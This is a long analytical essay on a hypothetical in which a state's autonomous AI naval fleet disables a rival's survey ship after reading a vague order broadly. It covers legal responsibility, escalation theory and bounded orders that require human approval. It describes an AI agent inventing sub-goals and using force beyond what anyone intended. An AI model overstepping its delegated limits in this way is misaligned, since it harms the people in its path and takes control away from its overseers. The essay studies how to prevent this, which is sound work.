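A would struggle under nearly all of these standards. Its fleet correctly identified the survey ship and observed that it had done nothing for six hours except follow a convoy, so A could only claim a mistake about what the ship was going to do next. Milanovic's exception for sudden emergencies cannot cover a threat that the fleet watched for that long, and if the link to headquarters was open, firing was hardly necessary.

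A's standing rules may have permitted the shot, but rules of engagement are a state's instructions to its own forces and cannot expand its right of self-defence. If they did authorise force against persistent shadowing, A's position is worse, because its officials approved the faulty rules. Nor would it help A much if the ship had been mapping the seabed without permission. A coastal state may have good grounds to object to unauthorised surveying, but it is not an armed attack.

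A's best argument would be about testing. If the navy had run thousands of varied test encounters with survey ships and the fleet had held its fire in every one, A could argue with some justification that the deployment was reasonable. B would answer that the shot was still unreasonable, and the outcome would depend on whether the law judges the deployment or the shot. States have not settled this question, and may prefer to leave it open until one of them faces a case like A's.

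If A is responsible, it has to stop the wrongful conduct, make reparation for the damage and, where appropriate, offer assurances that the conduct won't happen again. Because the vessels share their software, a serious assurance would have to cover all of them. Boutin adds that a state can break its obligations before any shot is fired, for example by continuing to develop a weapon it knows cannot comply with the law.

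### What a person can be guilty of

Criminal responsibility is much harder to establish than state responsibility. War crimes can occur only in an armed conflict, and A and B were at peace when the fleet fired. An admiral would be more likely to face an inquiry or a court in A than an international tribunal. To see how the criminal rules work, suppose instead that A and B are at war and the fleet sinks a ferry full of civilians.

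An admiral who told the fleet to sink ferries would be guilty of ordering a crime and could not use the software as a defense. Gaeta argues that a person who uses an autonomous weapon in an attack always performs the physical act of attacking, even if the weapon picks the target. Prosecutors still have to establish the user's state of mind.

An admiral who recklessly gave an AI fleet too much authority may escape criminal responsibility. He did not want the fleet to sink a ferry, but he sent it into a ferry route knowing that it often mistook ferries for troopships. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia seems to have accepted recklessness about whether the people under attack were civilians as enough for guilt. The International Criminal Court's rules require the attacker to know that they were civilians. The same decision could therefore be a crime before one court and not the other, although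 the ICC can also prosecute some attacks that cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. Gaeta adds that an admiral who keeps using a weapon after it has hit the wrong targets may find it hard to call the next such attack unintended.

The third form of guilt is *command responsibility*, which applies to superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death over atrocities by his troops in the Philippines. Lawyers associate his name with the idea that a commander is responsible for crimes he should have known about. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, sets the modern conditions. The commander must have had effective control over the forces, and must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes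 or about to. He must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for investigation, and the crimes must have resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

Knowledge is harder to prove for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously ignored information that clearly pointed to them. The minister who told A's navy to keep the strait open is therefore harder to convict than the admiral who passed the phrase on.

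Article 28 is hard to apply to a machine because it assumes that subordinates committed crimes, and software lacks the guilty mind that a crime requires. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon is a kind of subordinate. Their argument would help meet the requirement of control, but a prosecutor would still have to show an underlying crime. It may be simpler to judge the admiral for his own decisions to deploy the fleet and leave it at sea. The duty to punish would also have to be adapted. Since an admiral cannot punish a patrol vessel, he could instead take the fleet out of service, preserve its logs and report what happened.

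It is difficult to convict commanders for their subordinates' crimes even when all the subordinates are human. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not properly weighed the limits on what he could do from another country.

### What must a commander have foreseen?

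No admiral could have foreseen that this fleet would disable this ship on this particular morning. Commanders can't predict individual shots by human soldiers either, so the test of foreseeability has to concern kinds of harm. A very broad description ("the fleet may one day misjudge someone") makes every accident foreseeable and the commander liable for all of them, while a very narrow one makes no accident foreseeable. A fair test would probably be based on the errors that showed up in the navy's own trials and the ordinary traffic where the fleet was going to operate. If survey ships use a strait, for example, a commander can foresee that a fleet sent there will meet them.

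In *The Soldier's Share*, Kevin Schieman uses the example of the US Navy's Captor, a 1970s mine that lay on the seabed, listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo when it heard one. It was bound to make some mistakes. The commanders who used it were responsible for placing it where those mistakes were least likely to kill civilians, and for using it only when sinking a submarine was justified. Schieman concludes that, in general, the less a system understands, the more narrowly its commander must limit where and when it operates.

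He points out that soldiers who lose contact with headquarters can fall back on the commander's intent, and that it would be absurd to trust Captor in the same way. A's fleet falls between the two. It can follow a broad instruction well enough to look trustworthy, but its limits are harder to find than a mine's. Schieman compares such systems to teenagers, who may legally do some adult things before others. He recommends permitting them to do much less than they seem able to handle. The US Navy already does something similar with Aegis, the air-defence system on its larger warships. Aegis can engage targets without a human decision, but policy generally limits this to last-ditch defence at close range.

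Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* places the commander's duty even earlier. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people have to exercise judgement when they write the rules of engagement and set the limits. Filler thinks the main ethical risk in such a system is careless or ambiguous intent, and would sometimes prefer a simpler weapon that commanders understand to a more capable one that they don't. By this standard, an instruction as ambiguous as "keep the strait open" looks like a serious failing in itself.

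What a commander can foresee also changes over time. Before 2026 an admiral might have claimed that nobody expected an AI agent to cross a limit it had recognised. That claim would be hard to believe after the published results from AISI and the attack on Hugging Face, and impossible to believe after the fleet's first mistaken shot.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes everyone will take proper care and the machine will still kill someone it shouldn't have. The philosopher Robert Sparrow examined such cases in an influential 2007 article, "Killer Robots", about weapons sophisticated enough to choose targets for reasons of their own. He argued that the engineers cannot fairly be blamed, because they built a system whose choices nobody could fully predict and may have said so. The commander cannot be blamed for choices he cannot control, and the machine cannot be blamed because punishing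 it would mean nothing. But a just war, Sparrow argued, requires that someone answer for an unjust killing. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons, however accurate they were.

Schieman replies that Sparrow's standard of autonomy would rule out human soldiers too, since they do not fight for ends of their own. He argues that soldiers have always shared responsibility with the people who direct them. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape of a 14-year-old girl and murdered her and her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His superiors had every reason to know that he was unfit to carry a weapon, and Schieman holds them partly to blame. He thinks a commander who sends out a machine that cannot tell right from wrong is in much the same position, and should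 share the blame even if that is unfair.

The reply works well when a commander has been careless. It is weaker against Sparrow's hardest case, as the Green example shows. Schieman insists that the superiors' blame was independent of Green's, and that they would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone. If so, their blame did not include his. Green went to prison for life for what he did himself. If a machine had done the killing, the superiors would still have been to blame for their negligence, but it isn't obvious who would have been to blame for the killing itself.

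Schieman argues that a machine is a tool, so it has no share of responsibility to pass on to anyone. This is clearly right for Captor. It is less convincing for an agent that interprets its orders because, as Davidovic argues, human judgement may then no longer explain why one ship was hit and another was not. Yet the gap may not be as new as Sparrow supposed. When sentries and a commander make an honest mistake about villagers in the dark, the law may find nobody guilty, whether or not a computer was involved. The remaining gap in criminal blame is modest, limited to rare errors where the people involved were careful. The state can still pay compensation, and the military can still remove officers whose judgement it no longer trusts. Filler gives the example of a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. She loses her command, although nobody thinks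 she committed a crime.

People can also see a responsibility gap where none exists. Filler warns that leaders may use AI as a "moral car wash", so that a killing feels technically authorised and no longer their own. Outsiders can make the same mistake. When a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026, AI got much of the early blame, but later reporting pointed to human error. Investigators who start by looking for what the algorithm did wrong may never identify the people who chose the target or failed to check it.

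### Leaving it vague on purpose

So far we have assumed that the leaders didn't want the act. But some leaders do want it and take care not to say so, as Nixon seems to have done during the Lavelle affair.

The historian Ian Kershaw described an extreme form of this in Nazi Germany. He took his key phrase from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an agriculture official, who told colleagues that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended from above and that everyone had a duty to try to "work towards the Führer". In Kershaw's account, this is largely how the regime became more radical. Hitler set broad and often visionary aims. Officials competed to guess what would please him, those who guessed boldly gained power, and others learned from their success. Hitler gave his regional leaders ten years to make parts of conquered Poland German and promised not to ask about their methods.

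On paper that resembles mission command, with a goal, a time limit and freedom of method. But it set no limit on the means, and no superior wanted one. Such vagueness does not show that a leader was uninvolved. Hitler got what he wanted without having to specify it, and officials devised cruelties he had not yet thought of.

Prosecutors don't need an explicit command to charge a leader under the Rome Statute, which covers anyone who "orders, solicits or induces" a crime. But a hint is hard to prove, because an innocent remark can use the same words. The International Court of Justice considered the responsibility of states in 1980, in the case of the American hostages in Tehran. Ayatollah Khomeini had publicly urged students to step up attacks on American interests. The court did not think this general call made the seizure of the embassy an act of Iran, but it held that the continuing occupation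 became one when Iran officially approved it.

Vagueness could protect Iran at first only because the students were not state organs. It would not protect A, because A's fleet belongs to its navy. If A's leaders keep the rules vague on purpose, they can hope to protect themselves as individuals, but not the state.

There is a case for holding a leader who rewards overreach less responsible than one who orders it. An order fixes the act, while a reward leaves the subordinate free to refuse, and the leader may not know what form the next excess will take. But a leader who doesn't know has encouraged a whole class of acts, some of them perhaps worse than any he would have put in writing. He also benefits from each one and can still deny it. With human subordinates, the best argument for treating him more leniently is that the subordinate chose freely and carries part of the blame.

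That argument mostly doesn't apply to software. Suppose A's navy includes the disabling of the survey ship in the fleet's next round of training and scores it as a success. A promoted officer might still hesitate the next time, but the score is meant to make every vessel more likely to repeat the act. Whoever approves the score has come close to issuing a standing order, and there is no disobedient captain to share the guilt. A prosecutor would still have to show that this person understood how the score would affect the vessels' behavior, and the training records may include the score but no evidence of that understanding.

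## What should a rival conclude from such an act, and how should it respond?

B's government has perhaps a day to decide whether it is under attack, although lawyers may take years to settle what A owes for the survey ship. The government has little to go on beyond the disabled ship, A's first statements and what it already believed about A. Theories of signalling and escalation can help, although they mostly concern decisions made by people.

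### What a costly action reveals

Governments have good reasons to lie in a crisis, whether by threatening to fight when they won't or by denying an attack they are planning. The political scientist James Fearon argued in the 1990s that rivals therefore learn most from *costly signals*, meaning actions that would be too damaging for a bluffing government to copy. Some signals are costly at once, such as mobilising troops. Others, such as making a public promise, "tie the government's hands" and are costly only if it later backs down.

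If A's leaders had ordered the shot and said so, they would have sent a credible signal, because they would have considered this particular ship that morning and accepted the risk of war over it. With a delegated shot, they accepted that risk when they approved the rules and sent the fleet out, perhaps a year earlier, and took no new risk that morning. B should therefore infer little from the shot about what A's leaders want today, but a good deal about how much risk they were prepared to take.

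### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

A state may run such a risk on purpose. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, began with the problem that nobody believes a threat to start a nuclear war deliberately, since the war would also ruin the state that made the threat. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the state creates a situation that might get out of hand and that the rival can end by giving way. He later compared this to two climbers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where he might slip and pull the other down.

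Panter, in *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, considers an autonomous vessel that nobody can recall after launch. A state could send it to run a blockade and dare the other side to fire first. A vessel with remote operators would leave the state more room to back down, but a rival may not be able to tell which kind it faces. A state could even falsely claim that it cannot recall a vessel, to strengthen its bargaining position.

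The fleet's authority could have deterred B only if B knew about it, as with nuclear pre-delegation, and could reduce the danger by giving way. Suppose that, in the week A demanded that B's survey ships leave, it also announced that its fleet would judge hostile intent for itself. The shot would then look like the result of a gamble A took to pressure B. If A kept the rules secret, the shot was more probably a by-product of an arrangement that A found convenient. B can check A's past statements for itself, which isn't true of most questions about A's intentions.

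Schelling's argument also assumes that leaders have some idea how much danger they are creating. An article in War on the Rocks applies his ideas to AI and nuclear crises, and argues that faster decisions, weaker human control and disinformation make a crisis more subject to chance. Some of that risk would exist even if neither government had chosen it.

### Posen's inadvertent escalation

Leaders can also overlook a risk. In his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, the political scientist Barry Posen examined how a conventional war in Europe might turn nuclear without either side intending it. NATO ships hunting Soviet submarines in northern waters might have sunk some that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders could then have concluded that NATO was trying to disarm them, and felt pressure to use their missiles before losing them.

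*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020) gives a more recent version. In its scenario, set around 2030, NATO sends autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive back an invasion of the Baltics. Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same networks, so Moscow may see the strikes as the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent, even though NATO considers them a normal part of a conventional campaign.

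Something similar could happen in the strait on a smaller scale. B's survey ship might have been checking waters that its missile submarines use. A's software treated it as a ship lingering near a convoy, and nobody in A considered what its loss would mean for those submarines. Planners in Posen's cases misjudged how the rival would see an operation, whereas A's fleet fired without any planner having considered how B would see it.

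B can make the same kind of mistake when it responds. Suppose it disables one of A's vessels in return and considers the matter closed. A's other 19 vessels still have standing rules that permit force after a hostile act, and they may fire on whatever B has nearby. If they do, B's ministers will have started a battle after approving only a limited reply. Laird describes a related danger when fighting eases. Software designed to exploit every tactical opening might attack during a lull that the other side meant as an offer to talk.

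*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* goes further and argues that existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. This claim seems too strong for the strait, where one government decided how much to delegate and another has to decide how to respond. It is more plausible when software has to interpret a signal from people. B can partly avoid that situation by keeping its own autonomous vessels out of the area while its officials work out what happened.

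### How much does a delegated act reveal?

How much a delegated act reveals about today's decision depends on what A's headquarters was doing. If the link was down, it reveals little. But if officers watched the feeds for six hours and could have stopped the fleet, they made a decision that morning by letting it continue. Panter calls this difficulty the "autonomy/intent paradox". The more independently a vessel acts, the easier it is to trace its behaviour to its programming, but the harder it is to tell whether anyone intended a particular act.

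B also can't easily tell from a single shot how much risk A accepted. If the fleet fired at the third survey ship it met, A had probably accepted a high risk, but if 3,000 had passed safely before, A may have been quite careful. B knows roughly how many of its own ships have used the strait, so it can make this estimate without A's records.

A's leaders may not have known what risk they were taking. Nathan Leys warns in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that civilian policymakers and military commanders may have different ideas of what such weapons can do. A minister who thought the fleet would only follow suspicious ships didn't knowingly accept a one-in-a-hundred chance that it would disable one. This makes the minister look less hostile, but it shouldn't reassure B much, because a government that doesn't understand its fleet could easily let it fire again. The rules may also date from an earlier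 government or a past crisis.

So a delegated act is decent evidence of the risk A ran, and weaker evidence that its leaders had considered and accepted that risk. B will learn more about the leaders' attitude from what they do once they know how the fleet interprets its rules.

B's voters may be less discriminating and call the shot deliberate even if they accept that nobody ordered it. In a 2003 experiment, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme knowing that it will harm the environment, and doesn't care. Most said that he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment and he was equally indifferent, most said that he did not help it intentionally. The comparison is imperfect, because the chairman knew that the harm would happen and A's leaders knew at most that it might.

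### A worked inference

B's analysts could set out their reasoning in numbers. All the figures here are invented. They consider three explanations, and before A says anything they assign these probabilities:

- A's government ordered the attack: 0.3.
- The fleet acted on delegated authority: 0.5.
- The fleet malfunctioned or went rogue: 0.2.

A apologises within hours. The analysts put the probability of a prompt apology at 0.1 if the attack was ordered, since a government that wanted the ship gone would probably defend its decision. They put it at 0.4 if the act was delegated, because some of A's officials may approve of what the fleet did, and at 0.5 if it was a malfunction or rogue act, which A has least reason to defend.

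Under Bayes' rule, each new probability is the starting probability times the matching likelihood, divided by the sum of all such products. The products here are 0.03, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 0.33. The probability that A ordered the attack is now 0.03/0.33, or about 9 per cent.

A month later the fleet disables another survey ship, and A has left the fleet's authority unchanged. The analysts put the likelihood of this at 0.6 if A is ordering the attacks, 0.5 if the fleet is using delegated authority, and 0.1 if the fleet is malfunctioning or rogue. The last figure is low because a government that had found a fault or a disobedient fleet would normally have taken the vessels out of service.

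| | Ordered | Delegated | Malfunction or rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A says anything | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Likelihood of a prompt apology | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| After the apology | 9% | 61% | 30% |
| Likelihood of a second act, authority unchanged | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| After the second act | 14% | 78% | 8% |

The second act mostly rules out a malfunction or rogue act. It barely helps distinguish an order from a delegation, because the analysts thought a second act almost equally likely under both. Even after two attacks, they think an order is less likely than they did at the start.

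That shouldn't reassure B, because A's leaders knew after the first shot that the fleet treated shadowing as hostile intent, and they left the rules unchanged. The second act may still be delegated, but A's leaders have now knowingly accepted the risk behind it. B may reasonably treat it almost as seriously as an ordered one.

The apology changed the result more than anything else, so the analysts should ask how easily A could fake it. If a government that had ordered the attack were as likely to apologise as one that had delegated it (0.4 instead of 0.1), the probability of an order after the apology would be about 29 per cent, almost where it started. An apology that came with compensation and a grounded fleet would be harder to fake than words alone, because a government that wanted B's ships out of the strait would be giving up what it had gained.

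The analysts also treat the apology and the second act as independent evidence under each explanation, but a devious government might have planned both together. They also assume that both attacks have the same explanation, although the first could have been delegated and the second ordered.

### What wargames and surveys have found

In practice, people may not reason like B's analysts. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the best-known wargame on the subject. Yuna Huh Wong and her colleagues set the game in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says they wanted to find out whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

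The machines escalated in ways that the human players neither expected nor managed to control. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, which is close to what Schelling had in mind.

The designers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. But the fighting went on until people died, and Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The report concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, although replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not make a state look less committed to its allies. It also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

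RAND called the study exploratory and recommended games with other scenarios. The study can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen. The players knew it was a game, and they worked from the designers' assumptions about how autonomous systems behave.

A more controlled set of games points the other way. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, in which players were unsure how far a rival great power had integrated AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy. Players generally tried to combine several kinds of pressure, including diplomacy and economic coercion. The result doesn't directly contradict RAND's, because CSIS varied what players believed about a rival's technology, while RAND's players responded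 to what their own and other machines did. Neither study shows how people respond when a rival says it never ordered an attack.

Research on drones addresses retaliation more directly. Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames and surveys to compare responses to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft, and found that losing a drone led to milder retaliation. Real cases give this some support. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike but called it off less than an hour beforehand, and the United States turned to cyber-attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries.

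A paper in The Forge, an Australian military publication, uses that incident to argue that uncrewed systems make escalation more likely, because leaders take greater risks when no crew is in danger. Economists call this *moral hazard*. The paper also describes an Iranian drone that entered Israeli airspace from Syria in 2018. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences. The cases suggest that drones can start a dangerous sequence of events, but the paper doesn't compare them with similar incidents involving crewed aircraft, so it can't show that the drones were the cause.

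B has lost a crewed ship to an uncrewed vessel, so Lin-Greenberg's finding would apply only to A's loss of a machine if B struck back. Retaliating against the fleet could be riskier than it looks. Voters in A might accept the loss calmly, but the fleet's own rules could turn the strike into a battle before those voters had heard about it. Panter also warns that vessels that appear uncrewed may have a few people aboard, especially while navies are still introducing them.

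Most surveys on autonomous weapons ask whether people would approve of using them. The cross-national experiment in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) was designed to improve on earlier surveys, which relied almost entirely on American respondents and often used "terrorist" targets. In other survey experiments, Americans blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths the more autonomous the drone was. If people in B felt the same way about A's leaders, the defence "we did not order it" might work rather well. But people may be more forgiving when judging their own armed forces than when judging a rival that has hit their ship.

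No published experiment seems to test retaliation after an accident with a rival's autonomous weapon, but one would not be hard to design. Researchers could give all respondents the same story about a disabled ship, and vary at random whether a commander ordered the attack, software acted on standing rules or a sensor failed. They could also vary whether the other state apologised and whether it changed the rules, then ask respondents what their own government should do. A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks calls for similar wargames, with controlled variables and enough repetitions to test a hypothesis, so that the field can "move beyond anecdote".

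### The incentive problem

B's response to this shot will show A and other states what penalty to expect for a delegated act. If "we did not order it" reduces the penalty, governments have a reason to give their machines more freedom and their officers fewer written orders. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, share Filler's worry that leaders may shift responsibility to AI, and think this is more likely if the AI seems human. Leaders will be more tempted to do this if rivals accept the excuse.

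Another invented calculation shows how small the discount can be. Suppose broad authority is worth 10 to A, because the fleet protects convoys without waiting for permission. That authority also brings a 0.2 chance of overreach, such as disabling a survey ship in B's territorial waters. A would not order this but would gain 5 from it, because other survey ships would stay away. If the fleet overreaches and B responds in full, A loses 60.

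The expected gain from broad authority is 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 11, and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 60, or 12. A loses 1 on average, so it would do better to keep the fleet in port. If B cuts the penalty by 10 per cent because nobody ordered the act, the expected penalty falls to 10.8 and A gains 0.2 on average. A breaks even when the cut is one-twelfth, or about 8 per cent, which is so small that B would hardly notice it had been lenient.

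The exact percentage depends on the figures, which put A close to indifference. More generally, a given penalty deters less as overreach becomes rarer. If the chance of overreach falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the penalty that B must exceed to make broad authority unattractive rises from 55 to 105. B would therefore have to respond more harshly to each mistake by a safer fleet, which its own public and other governments might find hard to accept.

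Punishing in full is also risky. A's leaders know they did not order the attack, so they may regard heavy retaliation as aggression and answer it. Game theorists have studied this problem as "noise" in repeated games, in which players sometimes hurt each other by mistake. Two players who always copy each other's last move can keep retaliating after a single error. In 1995 Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod found that it helps if players are generous and let some offences go unpunished, or are contrite and accept punishment for their own mistakes without hitting back. Contrition from A would also be evidence that the attack was not deliberate, because a government that had attacked on purpose would be less willing to absorb the response.

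Full punishment also removes A's reason to behave well afterwards. If B imposes the same penalty whether or not A apologises, A may as well defend the shot, and B loses the evidence an apology would have provided. If B treats an accident like an ordered attack, A's leaders also face no extra penalty for ordering the next one. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* draws on Schelling's point that a threat works only if the other side believes it will escape punishment by complying.

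### Three policies

B could treat the act as ordered, discount it, or make its response depend on whether A narrows the fleet's authority.

| Policy | What B does after the first act | What A learns | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as ordered | Imposes the full penalty, whatever A says | Broad authority is expensive, and apologies are useless | A conflict over an act no leader wanted |
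| Discount it | Reduces the penalty because nobody gave an order | Broad authority pays | More such acts, including ordered ones that A presents as delegated |
| Demand narrower authority | Imposes part of the penalty and holds back the rest while A changes the rules | Keeping broad authority is expensive | A refuses, or claims a change that B can't check |

The third policy looks best in most cases because it targets the rules, which A's leaders chose and can change, even though they did not choose to disable this ship. B can also make the demand without first settling whether the act came from an aggressive reading of the rules or a secret order.

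The earlier calculation made B's choice look harder than it is, because it limited A to accepting broad authority or leaving the fleet in port. Suppose A can also choose narrower authority, under which the fleet fires only after an attack or with an officer's approval, and that this is worth 7 to A, with a 0.02 chance of overreach. With the full penalty of 60, narrow authority is worth 5.9 to A (7 + 0.1 − 1.2) and broad authority is worth −1. B could now discount the penalty by up to 64 per cent before A preferred broad authority.

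B might therefore impose a penalty of 25 for the first act and threaten to impose the other 35 if A does not change its rules. With a penalty of 25, broad authority is worth 6 to A and narrow authority 6.6, so A has a reason to choose the narrower rules from the start. Without a penalty for the first act, A could give its fleet broad authority until it was caught. The threat of the remaining 35 gives A a reason to change its rules after an incident, provided A believes that B will then drop the threat.

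In the strait, B would first move its ships out of the fleet's reach and ask A to order the vessels to stop firing. If B wanted to retaliate, expelling diplomats or restricting trade would be safer than attacking a vessel whose companions might shoot back. B could then ask for compensation and a specific change, such as a rule that shadowing never counts as hostile intent. A demand to "keep your AI under control" would be too vague, since A could agree to it without changing anything.

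This approach has limits. If B has good evidence of an order, such as an intercepted message, it should treat the act as ordered. If the vessels keep firing, B has to protect its ships first, regardless of who chose the targets. Qatar took the same view of Iran's attacks. If a second act occurs under unchanged rules, B should impose on A the penalty it had held back.

Checking compliance is harder. B can watch whether its ships pass safely, but 30 quiet passages would make it 95 per cent confident only that the fleet fires at fewer than about one ship in ten. A could also restore the old settings overnight. (Notification and outside checks might help with this.)

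A may object that B is using one damaged ship to gain more freedom to operate in the strait. The objection has some merit, because narrower rules would let B's ships follow convoys more closely, and a ship that seemed to be surveying might one day attack. B could answer by accepting the same limits on its own autonomous vessels, or by agreeing that its survey ships will keep a set distance from convoys. Even if only one state adopts limits at first, doing so may be worthwhile, because a state that already limits its own fleet can more credibly ask a rival to do the same. Breaking Defense (2024) describes a Center for a New American Security report, based on a wargame with the Hoover Institution, that recommends Washington take the lead on rules to prevent collisions and escalation between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles.

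## How can a state delegate to AI and still be understood?

A government can change its fleet's rules more easily before the fleet sails than after the fleet has disabled a ship. State A could have given its navy an order that covered more of what A cared about, and told State B enough about that order for B to understand what the fleet did.

### A bounded order for the strait

The new order begins by stating the full aim: "Ships of every state, including B, can pass safely, and A and B are still at peace when the patrol ends." This defines *open* and adds the concern for peace that the original phrase omitted. Seven limits follow, with invented figures.

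| Limit | What the order says | What B might otherwise think | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Stay within five nautical miles of the convoy route and out of B's territorial waters. | A is pushing into B's waters. | The fleet has to break off a chase at the line. |
| Duration | The authority lasts 30 days. The weapons then lock until an officer renews it. | A's present leaders chose a rule that their predecessors wrote. | None, unless the authority lapses during an encounter |
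| Targets | Use force only against surface vessels, never against submarines, aircraft or anything on shore. | A is hunting B's missile submarines or preparing an invasion. | The fleet has to call crewed ships to deal with other threats. |
| Weapons | Use warning lights, water cannon and a small gun aimed at the engine. | A wants to sink the ship. | The fleet has to come close first, which takes minutes. |
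| Hostile intent | Aiming weapons at the convoy, laying mines in its path and steering to ram it count. Following, watching and ignoring the radio never do, however long they last. | A treats B's presence as an attack. | An attacker that hides its purpose gets the first move. |
| Approval | A named officer approves any fire at a crewed vessel, unless waiting would let it hit the convoy. | A's government is hiding behind its software. | About four minutes |
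| Lost link | After ten minutes without contact, stay with the convoy and fire only to stop an attack under way. After six hours, go home. | A is still ordering attacks after announcing a halt. | Jamming takes away most of the fleet's freedom to act. |

Under this order, the fleet could still stop a survey ship that turned to ram a tanker, but it could not fire on a survey ship for shadowing.

An officer needs the four minutes to look at the feed and answer. A ship doing 15 knots covers a quarter of a nautical mile per minute. If it turns to ram a nearly stationary tanker from two miles away, the officer has eight minutes, which is enough. From half a mile away, the officer has only two, so the fleet has to decide alone. An agreement that B's ships will stay well over a mile from convoys would give people time to decide.

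Ordinary code can enforce the limits on area, duration and weapons, and the timer for a lost link, but it cannot enforce the limit on hostile intent. The approval requirement helps here by reversing command by negation for most shots at crewed ships, so the AI may not fire unless headquarters approves.

The requirement also makes the fleet's acts easier to classify. Under the original four-word order, a shot at the survey ship could have been ordered, or it could have come from an aggressive reading of the order or a fault. Under the new order, a shot at a crewed ship that was only following the convoy was either authorized by a named officer or broke a written limit. If B knows the rule, it can ask which officer authorized the shot.

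### Who may give such an order?

A good order is of little use if the officer who signs it doesn't understand the weapon. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that American policy covers the development of autonomous weapons far better than their use. He thinks people are always in control of these weapons, because they design them and decide when and where to send them. He therefore wants the Pentagon to define, under four "pillars", what those people must do before they activate a weapon.

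For *certification*, one organisation would take charge of doctrine for autonomous weapons, and operators would train in classes and simulated missions to earn a formal qualification. *Authority* concerns who may release the weapon. Deveraux would let division-level or joint commanders control systems that search for targets deep in enemy territory, and let brigades or battalions control less controversial ones. He warns against reserving every decision for the defence secretary, because that would make a tactical tool too slow to use.

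*Restrictions* include general bans, such as one on attacking vehicles that look civilian, and a checklist for each mission. The staff would have to set engagement areas, flight paths and the longest time a system may operate without human contact. Under *accountability*, units would have to investigate mistakes, and the Pentagon could keep a database of mishaps like the one it uses for aviation safety.

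The bounded order follows this checklist fairly closely, except that Deveraux prefers to forbid particular actions and leave the rest to commanders. That makes sense in a war, when too much caution can get people killed, but in a peacetime strait A has more to fear from an action that nobody thought to forbid.

His theory of control is also weaker for an AI agent than for the weapons he mostly discusses, which search an area for radars or rocket launchers. He argues that proper planning by a certified staff satisfies the requirement for human judgement. But the staff will not have judged a sub-goal that the agent invents later, such as keeping ships at a distance. Davidovic's objection applies here, because good planning may not explain why a particular ship became a target.

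Limits on area and time have some history. In the 1980s the US Navy built an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that flew to an area and searched for a target by itself, but the Navy never used it against an enemy. The Air Force and Army later developed a small munition that could loiter and hunt for vehicles. According to Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, the munition passed its tests, but leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong things, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

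### Deciding before the link goes down

Since the 1970s, patients have written advance care directives to refuse treatments near the end of life, when they may be unable to speak for themselves. S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a military equivalent, the *advance control directive*, in her chapter *Meaningful Human Command* (the paper by Hepworth and colleagues has the same main title). A commander would use it to authorise in advance what an autonomous system may do during a period when no one can usefully intervene.

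The directive would describe the system and the conditions it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, the law that applies, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander. It would also set safety procedures, explain how to recover a damaged vehicle and specify what records the system must keep. Devitt wants it to cover inaction too, such as whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret patrol should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat.

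The commander would prepare by rehearsing with experts in a simulator that changes the speed of events. It would slow down a missile defence system, which acts too fast for people to follow, and speed up a patrol, which is so slow that attention drifts. If it condensed the six hours of shadowing into ten minutes, an admiral could watch 30 versions in five hours. One of them might show the fleet adding "vessel has ignored nine warnings" to its memory, and the admiral could ask what the fleet would do next.

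Consent would count only if it was informed, as in medicine. Devitt thinks a commander who received selective information could not be fully responsible for what followed. This gives officers a reason to demand bad news about a system, and anyone who withheld it would have to answer for withholding it.

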